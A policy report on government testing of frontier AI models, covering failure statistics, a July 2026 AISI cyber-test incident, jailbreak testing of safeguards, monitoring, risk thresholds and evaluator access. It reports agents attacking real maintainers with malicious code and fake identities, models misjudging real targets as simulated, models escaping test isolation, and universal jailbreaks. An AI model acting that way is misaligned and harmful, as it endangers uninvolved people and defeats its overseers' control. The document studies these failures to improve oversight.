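Developers often give outside testers a short time with a new model. Testers can use more computers to run many attacks at once, but they can't speed up a laboratory trial with volunteers, and people still need time to read the unusual transcripts. A day of testing also can't show how an agent behaves on a job that lasts weeks.

Even the developer may not have enough time to test a model before release. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment before giving the model to more of its own staff. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, when staff were using the model under monitoring, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The institute concludes that developers should keep testing before release but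 rely more on releasing a model in stages, monitoring its use and requiring fresh approval as they go. This would catch problems that take weeks to develop, though some users would encounter them before the developer did.

### Why rare failures escape

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

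(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A model that never fails in 300 trials may still fail about 1% of the time. If people use it a million times a day, it could fail up to 10,000 times a day. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show whether it is.

As an approximation, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n. To show that a model used a million times a day fails no more than once a day on average, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. This is feasible for a question that a computer can mark, but for an attack on Zero Energy, at $168 a run, it would cost about $500 million.

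The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers learn much less from 300 rewordings of the same question than from 300 different questions. Criminals don't pick questions at random, either. If one wording in a million gets past a safeguard, people will look for it and then share it, so a low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence that the safeguard will withstand deliberate misuse.

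### AISI's cyber test of July 2026

Evaluators can reduce several of these errors by making tests more realistic, but a realistic test of a hacking agent can reach real people. In July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, each time giving an agent a security challenge to solve on a simulated network.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had given the agents in the test open internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. The agents ran on virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems, and none of them tried to break out. But AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

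On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff discovered that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier.

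AISI reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs in which Mythos 5 took them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, but this is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. Some agents found and used things that earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not independent. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but this is weak evidence too. Even if their runs were independent, 44 runs without such actions would be consistent with a true rate of nearly 7%.

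The set-up was partly to blame. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within its scope. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough as models improved.

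AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, although in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

### What the replays showed

To find out whether Mythos 5 knew that it was acting against real people, AISI's researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran the model through it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently decided its targets were part of a simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Stating outright that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make attacks less common, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

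A developer whose model misbehaves in a simulation can argue that the model was playing along and would never do it for real. The July incident weakens that defence, because Mythos 5 used similar reasoning when its targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model seems to think the situation is fake. They found similar results in other companies' models.

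We can't tell from the replays what the model believed in July. The targets in the replays were simulated, so the model was right to think so even when its reasons were bad. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but also said more often that they were in a test. They may be better behaved, or only better at spotting a simulation. Anthropic did its own analysis and was fairly blunt about Mythos 5, calling its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

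### The pause and the repairs

AISI stopped all related evaluations on 28 July, cut off its staff's access to the most capable models and then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It published its account a week later. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had by then scanned around 40,000 transcripts of old tests for similar behaviour.

AISI spent about nine weeks on repairs, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, before resuming most testing at the start of October.

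| Part of the test | In July | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | On by default for cyber ranges | Off unless staff can justify it, with finer limits on what agents can reach |
| Monitoring | General security checks, which noticed the problem after it had begun | Monitoring of each run as it happens, which can flag or block an action |
| Task design | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed | Extra checks that agents can solve the task as intended |
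| Assumption about the agent | Alignment training would keep it within the task | A capable agent may try to go beyond the task, so the environment has to contain it |

AISI still turns off the cyber classifiers when it measures capability, as it did for Zero Energy.

The new approach is safer because it doesn't depend on the agent's good intentions. A human maintainer stopped the worst attack in July, but another maintainer might have been less careful.

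### Who oversees the testers?

The maintainer had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Volunteers in an uplift study consent and can leave, but AISI's agents involved strangers who did not know a government test was under way. AISI points out that its job is to uncover this kind of behaviour before more capable models are in wide use. The incident did teach it something important, but other people bore some of the risk.

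Irregular, a private security firm, had the same problem as AISI. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during tests in which Irregular had meant to isolate them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

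One of those four cases happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests with internet access. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. So testers can cause harm and not learn of it for months, and a laboratory that reports no incidents may not have looked hard enough.

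At present the testers mostly oversee themselves. AISI chose the settings for the July test, noticed that something was wrong, investigated it and wrote the report. Kobie (2026) reported in *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* that Anthropic paused some testing after its own incidents and resumed it under new rules it had introduced itself. AISI answers to ministers, but few of them could judge whether a sandbox is secure.

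AISI also said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently, although the two had not yet agreed on the scope. METR has the expertise, but it also tests frontier models, so this would be a review by a peer, and it would come after the event. By contrast, a British laboratory has to notify the Health and Safety Executive before it first works with dangerous pathogens, and the executive's inspectors can stop the work. Laboratories that test AI agents have no similar arrangement.

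Outside approval would slow tests that are already short of time, and most people qualified to give it work for developers or other evaluators. But very few tests need both the open internet and an agent without its safeguards. Having an outsider check the sandboxes for those tests beforehand would take little effort, and might have caught the faulty prompts in July.

### Comparing results across countries

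Two institutes can test the same model and get different scores because one allowed more tokens or used a better prompt. The International Network tries to reduce such differences, or at least get its members to record them. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, though Chinese developers make several of the strongest open-weight models.

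The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it took its present name, focused on measurement and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

Members of the Network also run joint testing exercises. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1. In July 2025 members tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. These exercises are useful even if the models are out of date by the time the results appear, because institutes that try to run the same test and get different answers learn something about their methods that none of them could have discovered alone.

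In its first best-practice document, published in July 2026, NAAIMES recommends that evaluators always score models' answers in the same way, using the same criteria and graders. How they obtain the answers can depend on what they want to find out. To test whether a prompt works better on one model than another, they should hold the prompt constant. To find out the most that each model can do, they may need a different prompt for each, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. In both cases, they should keep full transcripts and record the model version, the company hosting it, the settings and whether the safeguards were on, so that another institute can work out why its result differs.

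The document covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities, whose questions someone else has already written. It does not explain how to interpret the results. It also leaves out uplift studies and tests of agents, safeguards and propensities, so it covers little of the evidence that worries governments most. It would not cover Zero Energy or the replays of the July incident. Members plan to write further guidance, particularly on agents.

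Even for simple automated tests, the document leaves some questions open:

- Is it good practice to run a cheaper version of a test that uses less computing?
- What should evaluators do first if they can't afford to do everything?
- How can they measure a model's awareness of a test if it never mentions it?
- How can they prevent a model's unintended refusals from lowering its score?

In answer to the second question, France's institute has proposed that evaluators begin by asking who will use the result, for which decision, and what finding would change that decision. They can then run a light test and go further only if it finds something. This is sensible for most purposes, but a light test is the kind most likely to miss a capability that takes effort to bring out. Evaluators also have no settled method for testing whole products, a problem AISI listed among the open questions in February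 2026.

No member has to follow the document, and the members don't all want the same things from the Network. NIST (2026) said CAISI would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for high standards of measurement. The advice may still matter in the EU, where developers that sign the code of practice have to show that their evaluations are valid and that others can reproduce them. The AI Office needs some basis for deciding whether they have done so.

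## How do findings become safeguards?

AISI and CAISI cannot order anybody to act on their findings, so the research makes people safer only if somebody else uses it. The model's developer may repair a safeguard or change its release plans. Other developers may adopt a better practice, which can eventually become a technical standard. A law may require action after a bad test result. Likely targets of an attack can also improve their own defences, whatever the developer does.

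### Private reports and repairs

Government testers can attack a developer's safeguards, privately report what they find, wait for a fix and then attack again. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of this work on 12 September 2025.

In July 2025, CAISI (now CAISSI) looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new ones. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. CAISI's trial attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

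This is the clearest public example of government testing leading to a repair, because the flaws were specific, and OpenAI confirmed them and said how quickly it fixed them. CAISI at first thought attackers could not use the flaws, and learned otherwise only after more analysis, so a shorter test might have missed the danger. OpenAI does not mention a retest.

AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse took longer. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings roughly every week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. In response, OpenAI changed product settings that had let some content avoid moderation, corrected how it enforced its policies, and further trained the classifiers that filter requests and answers. It also used a set of AISI's jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring.

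AISI kept testing as OpenAI made these changes, and concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many different harmful requests, took sophisticated techniques. The search also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. However, AISI had help that criminals don't get, including access to the monitor's reasoning and an exemption from bans, so criminals might never have found some of the flaws that OpenAI repaired.

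Anthropic let both governments' testers attack several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen what people ask Claude and what it answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) doesn't report how many weaknesses they found or how many hours they spent. Anthropic patched some weaknesses and improved its detection of others. After one jailbreak, it rebuilt the safeguard's architecture, because a patch would have stopped that jailbreak but left similar ones working. OpenAI's account describes no change as large as this.

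The rebuilt system may be an ancestor of the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the later version, and none got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. That is a demanding target, though, since a criminal may need only one answer. The system refused only one request in 2,000 in ordinary use. The following month, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

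So far, repairs have made safeguards harder to defeat without making them secure. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, but the effort this took varied a lot. For two models released six months apart, it rose from about 10 minutes of an expert's time to more than seven hours, roughly a fortyfold increase. That would put off a casual user, but an expert could still do it in a day.

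### Decisions about release

A test result can also affect when a developer releases a model, who gets to use it and what protections it has. A factsheet from the British government's AI Security Institute says the institute's findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but gives no example. The clearest public examples come from the companies' own tests.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models had. Its tests had not shown that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but the company could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July.

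Testing has also delayed a release. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, because it could not take the weights back once they were published. It then trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible, judged that even this copy fell short of its "High" risk level, and published the original model's weights in August. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software before similar models became widely available.

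Government testers did more to improve the protections than to shape these decisions. For example, AISI helped strengthen the biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent, but OpenAI required strong safeguards because of its own assessment. No developer appears to have said publicly that it postponed a model because of a finding by AISI or CAISI.

This may understate their influence, because a company that quietly drops a launch date after a call from AISI has little reason to announce it. But a finding that arrives two days before a launch, when customers and investors are expecting the model, has to be very bad to delay it, since adding a filter is much easier for the company.

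### Best practice and standards

A description of good practice can help all developers, not just the one that receives a private report. On 22 September 2026, the Prime Minister committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for the most capable AI. On 12 October, the AI Security Institute (AISI) followed with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a paper on what developers should do.

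The paper argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage its risks and oversee it. It warns in particular that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. An unreleased model may already be writing the company's code and running its experiments, with access to internal systems that customers don't have. The practices AISI considers most urgent are therefore technical controls for secure development and better oversight of the most capable systems, not just more testing before launch.

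The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since covered monitoring in more detail in its *Technical primer* of 2 December 2026. The primer defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A good monitor would detect an agent making a mistake or attempting something unauthorised, then block the action or alert a person. AISI's researchers had already attacked the monitors that frontier companies use internally, and published early lessons in July.

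The October paper says that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wants instead to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort. AISI lacks the power to impose requirements, but there is also a good technical reason not to impose them. Many monitoring techniques are new, and nobody knows their limits very well. Some of the most useful could stop working as AI develops, for example if models no longer write out their reasoning in words people can follow. A rule requiring one of these techniques might keep companies using it long after it had become useless.

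The drawback of a voluntary approach is that the most careless developers are the least likely to volunteer.

It is too early to say whether the paper has changed what any developer does. AISI's test incident of July 2026 has had more visible effects. AISI rebuilt its own controls. OpenAI promised to review how it approves outside tests that need internet access or weaker safeguards, and when testers must stop. It also planned to discuss shared practices with national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers.

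For AISI's advice to become a formal standard, developers would first have to try it and find out which parts work. A standards body, such as the British Standards Institution or its European and international counterparts, would then set up a committee to write precise requirements that an auditor could check. "Monitor your agents well" would have to become something like "record every action an agent takes outside its test environment, and review alerts within an hour". Other experts would comment on the draft and national bodies would vote on it. An international standard often takes about three years, and companies can ignore it unless a law or contract requires them to follow it.

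Britain has turned voluntary security guidelines into law before, for household devices that connect to the internet. In October 2018 the government published a voluntary code of 13 security guidelines for these devices, developed with the National Cyber Security Centre. A European standards body adopted a version of the code in 2019 and a full European standard in 2020. Parliament passed a law in 2022, and three of the guidelines became legal requirements in April 2024. Manufacturers selling in Britain can no longer use easily guessed default passwords, and they must say how to report a flaw and how long they will provide security updates.

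That took five and a half years for fairly uncontroversial rules about doorbells and baby monitors. If AI's cyber abilities doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in early 2026, they would double 14 times in that period. A standard for frontier developers would have to be developed much faster, or specify the result a safeguard must achieve and leave the method open.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

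The law can specify in advance which duties a test result triggers. Most of the thresholds for action come from the companies' own safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model has them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Every policy in METR's original study used capability thresholds.

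Setting thresholds early lets people agree on what would be too dangerous before they know whose model will reach that point first. A company is more likely to accept strict protections for a hypothetical model than for one it hopes to launch next week.

| Source | Threshold | Who judges whether a model has reached it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" cyber capability | Can write working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions | OpenAI | Safeguards before release |
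| OpenAI, "Critical" cyber capability | Can find and exploit such flaws in hardened systems by itself, or carry out a sophisticated attack given only a goal | OpenAI | Safeguards during development as well |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers that the provider defines | The provider, subject to the AI Office's supervision | No release unless the provider judges the risk acceptable; a report to the AI Office |
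| California's SB 53 | Thresholds in the developer's published framework | The developer, though the attorney general can sue | Whatever the framework promises |

The wording of OpenAI's levels comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* and Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test*. Le360 also reports that early tests of Astra prompted OpenAI to consider whether the model had reached "Critical". The company eventually decided that it had. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI should halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so it can continue if it is satisfied with its own protections.

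Vague words also leave companies a good deal of discretion. "Meaningful" help could mean saving an expert an afternoon or turning a beginner into a competent intruder. It's debatable whether a network like Zero Energy, with strong software defences but nobody monitoring it, counts as "hardened".

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI limits this discretion somewhat. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and most of the other large developers signed. Its safety and security chapter requires providers of models with systemic risk to consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, they define measurable tiers of risk, usually based on capabilities.

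The provider then tests the model and compares the results with its tiers, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty. A framework that METR (2025) published in November has the same structure. If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, or withhold it. It must also send the AI Office a report explaining the decision and the evidence for it.

Suppose a provider places a model in a dangerous tier once it can complete half of a set of expert hacking tasks. The test is imprecise, so the provider sets a margin of 15 percentage points, which lowers the cutoff to 35%. If a new model scores 38%, the provider has to treat it as if it had reached the tier and strengthen its safeguards. With a larger set of tasks, the provider could justify a smaller margin. Better measurement therefore benefits the provider commercially, because it reduces the chance of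 restricting a harmless model.

Government research can influence this process without a change in the law. Signatories promise a state-of-the-art framework, and the code defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". If AISI shows that tests with small token limits badly understate what models can do, a provider that keeps using small limits will find it harder to claim that its tests are state of the art. The AI Office can ask the provider why it still uses them without waiting for a new standard.

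The weak point is that the provider still chooses the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The code asks for qualified outside evaluators in many cases but allows exceptions, such as when a provider can't find any. In California, a developer has even more freedom over what to promise. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) argues that how the state implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond California.

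The frameworks have changed what companies write down, and probably some of the protections they use. There is less evidence that the law has changed companies' decisions. Enforcement began only in August 2026, and no provider is publicly known to have kept a model off the market because it crossed a tier under the code.

### Defences outside the model

If the developer does nothing, or the dangerous model comes from a company that no government can influence, people can still protect the likely targets. In Britain, protecting them from cyberattacks is mainly the job of the NCSC, which advises everyone from government departments to small businesses.

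The NCSC responded to AISI's Zero Energy result the day it came out. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that frontier models' progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the practical advice as connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours.

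A company can close old remote login pages and install updates sooner without knowing which AI model an attacker will use. No AI can break in through a login page that has been closed. When a software maker publishes an update, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs, then attack customers who haven't installed it yet. Capable models make that work faster, so updating every two weeks, which was reasonable in 2023, may now leave systems exposed for a long time.

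Following the advice is harder. A hospital can't always update a scanner's computer within hours, because the manufacturer may have to approve the change and a faulty update could cancel a day's appointments. Small businesses often have nobody assigned to read the NCSC's blog. Press coverage helps a little. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), a report by news agency AFP, brought the result to a wider audience the next day.

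AISI's finding prompted the NCSC to issue a warning, which makes this the quickest of the five routes. There is no evidence yet on how many organisations acted on the warning.

Companies that make DNA to order can provide a similar defence in biology by checking whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. These checks work whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook. British guidance recommends them but does not require them.

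### Following Zero Energy

AISI's finding that two OpenAI models could take over the Zero Energy network could in principle lead to action by all five routes.

OpenAI decides whether to fix anything. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so its finding doesn't identify a flaw in those safeguards for OpenAI to fix. Somebody would have to test the public versions and show that a user can get past the safeguards to reach the same ability. If nobody does, or if OpenAI considers an attack too difficult to matter, the finding won't lead to a fix by this route.

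OpenAI also decides who can use the models. It had released them with protections before AISI published, but it could still restrict the most dangerous cyber work to customers whose identity it has checked. Legitimate security firms want the same abilities, however, and OpenAI would lose some of their business if a competitor had less strict checks.

AISI can propose, for example, that developers test such models against live defenders before giving them to their own staff. Developers decide whether to adopt the practice, and a standards committee would decide whether to make it a formal standard. Many of the people who understand the subject well enough to sit on that committee work for developers, so it may struggle to agree on anything that would slow developers down.

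In the EU, OpenAI first has to judge what the result means for its risk tiers and whether its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The AI Office can question that judgement. The two would probably argue mainly about the lack of defenders and safeguards in AISI's test. The Office also has few evaluators, who might have more urgent cases.

The NCSC has given its advice, but thousands of managers, each with a limited budget and other priorities, decide whether and when to act on it. A water company may accept the advice in December and have no money for the work until April.

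Four of the five routes thus depend partly or wholly on OpenAI or its competitors. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published two weeks before AISI's result, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including one in the independent verification of safety claims. That gap matters here because the Zero Energy test did not examine OpenAI's claim that its safeguards contain the danger.

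### Did the research cause the change?

Companies rarely say which government finding led to which change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before the models' release, but that count doesn't show how many the developers would have found anyway. OpenAI ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards in 2025, and Anthropic pays outsiders who report flaws.

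The public accounts also depend on each other. NIST cited the two companies' posts of September 2025 as evidence that CAISI's research had led to concrete improvements, and the AI Security Institute directed readers to the same posts. The companies have an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works, and the institutes in showing that they are useful. The accounts may still be accurate, and the detail about ChatGPT Agent is fairly convincing, but praise from these four organisations is weaker evidence than four independent assessments would be.

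Safeguards often have more obvious causes than government research. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI hardened its test environments and expanded its monitoring. According to KEYT, a Californian television station, the company's head of research said the work was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again". AISI had been studying monitoring and loss of control for years, and its research may have helped OpenAI choose what to do. From outside, though, the incident looks like the main reason OpenAI acted.

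The best evidence about repairs would be a dated log showing who reported each flaw, how serious it was, when the developer fixed it and whether the fix passed a retest. It should also show whether the developer's own testers had found the flaw independently. Suppose AISI reports 12 flaws and the developer's team has found 30, with three flaws on both lists. Nine of AISI's flaws were then new to the developer, and AISI can reasonably claim that it got those flaws fixed sooner. If 11 of the 12 were on both lists, AISI's testing added very little.

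The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. The developer's team found three of AISI's 12, or a quarter. If it finds a quarter of all flaws, and it found 30, there are about 120 in total, of which the two teams have found 39. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. Developers could give AISI the figures for this calculation in confidence, and AISI could publish the totals without revealing how any of the attacks work.

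A retest should include new attacks as well as the ones in the original report, because a developer can block a known jailbreak without making the safeguard stronger. Testers should also compare the same product before and after the repair. The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours was between two different models, so it can't show whether AISI's advice, the developer's own work or something else caused the improvement.

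A developer could write down its release plan before seeing the government's test results. If it planned an open launch and then chose a restricted one, the results probably influenced the decision. If the plan stayed the same, the tests did not change the decision, though they may still have been useful as a check.

The NCSC's advice is the easiest to evaluate, because the centre already scans British systems connected to the internet for known weaknesses. It could measure how far the number of exposed systems falls in the weeks after a warning, and how quickly organisations install an important update. A fall wouldn't prove that the warning caused it, since news of a large attack might have the same effect. To separate the two effects, the NCSC could send direct warnings to a random half of the organisations with a minor weakness, and to the other half two weeks later.

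## Who decides what government scientists may test and publish?

In Britain and the United States, developers decide which unreleased models government scientists may test, and they influence what the scientists publish. During 2026 the White House also began to influence both. The EU's AI Office can legally demand access to a model, but Britain's AISI and the US CAISI have to ask. AISI can therefore retest a repaired safeguard only if the developer gives it access to the model again.

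### What voluntary access covers

In August 2024 NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under which its institute would receive major new models before and after their release. In July 2025 Britain and OpenAI signed a memorandum, which was not legally binding, promising a programme for sharing technical information with AISI. Neither announcement specified a minimum testing period or who could cut material from a report. The best guide to such terms is what developers and testers have disclosed about particular tests.

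An agreement has to specify which version of the model the testers get. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, during training. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. An early checkpoint gives testers more time, but the released version may behave differently, so testers have to repeat at least some of the work.

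Testing even an early checkpoint may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened long before outside testing usually begins, so testing the final version could not have prevented it. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour, which testers can't learn much about from a copy of the model.

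The time available for testing varies. AISI worked with OpenAI on biological safeguards for about three months in 2025, whereas METR said in April of that year that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time. If the agreement sets no minimum testing time, a developer that is behind schedule can shorten the testing to keep its launch date.

Testers also need more than the model's answers. They want to see its chain of thought, the reasoning it generates before answering, to find out whether it is cheating or has detected that it's being tested. They want to know how a safeguard works so that they can attack it efficiently. Developers guard both the chain of thought and the details of safeguards because competitors could learn from them.

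The developer normally sees the results first, which is sensible when there is a flaw to repair. Deciding what to publish is a separate step. OpenAI said in the same survey that it reports outside testers' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. METR wrote each developer a private report, the developers approved which non-public details it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. A tester that publishes something against a developer's wishes may not get the next model, and AISI faces this problem too, although it is a government body and METR is not.

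### What Anthropic and OpenAI gave independent evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The terms that followed are more detailed than anything public about AISI's agreements.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The company thinks evaluators should not hold shares in the developer they evaluate or depend on it financially. The six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal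 AI Tools* (2026) explains that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI signed up four organisations in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, published its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
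|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, close to what Anthropic's risk team has | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models with their chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Developer's control over the report | No veto, but can require some redactions | Can request redactions of confidential information, though not because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions of non-public information; no results about internal-only models |

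Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing and approves the staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it plans to publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It can take disagreements with OpenAI to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the complete report.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and these are often a company's most capable. If Transluce finds that one deceives its operators, the committee will learn of it, but Transluce can't tell the public or, presumably, AISI.

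Apollo faces a different restriction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish that. If the logs are inconclusive, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence only its staff can provide.

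METR sets its own priorities in its work on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, but a possible takeover makes its role as an independent assessor awkward.

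NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for disclosure periods, which let the company ask an assessor to delay publication. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might therefore be unable to reach a firm conclusion.

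Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work because it had insisted on the right to do so, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency." AISI and CAISI could ask for the same right. Explaining these limits reveals no trade secrets, and without that explanation readers can't tell whether a test found nothing because there was nothing to find or because the developer kept the testers away from it.

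### Britain's 17 days without access

Governments can also restrict access to AI models. In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that the White House had started deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest American models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those decisions themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

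On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cyber security, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official said the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", although in earlier years AISI had tested many American models before their release.

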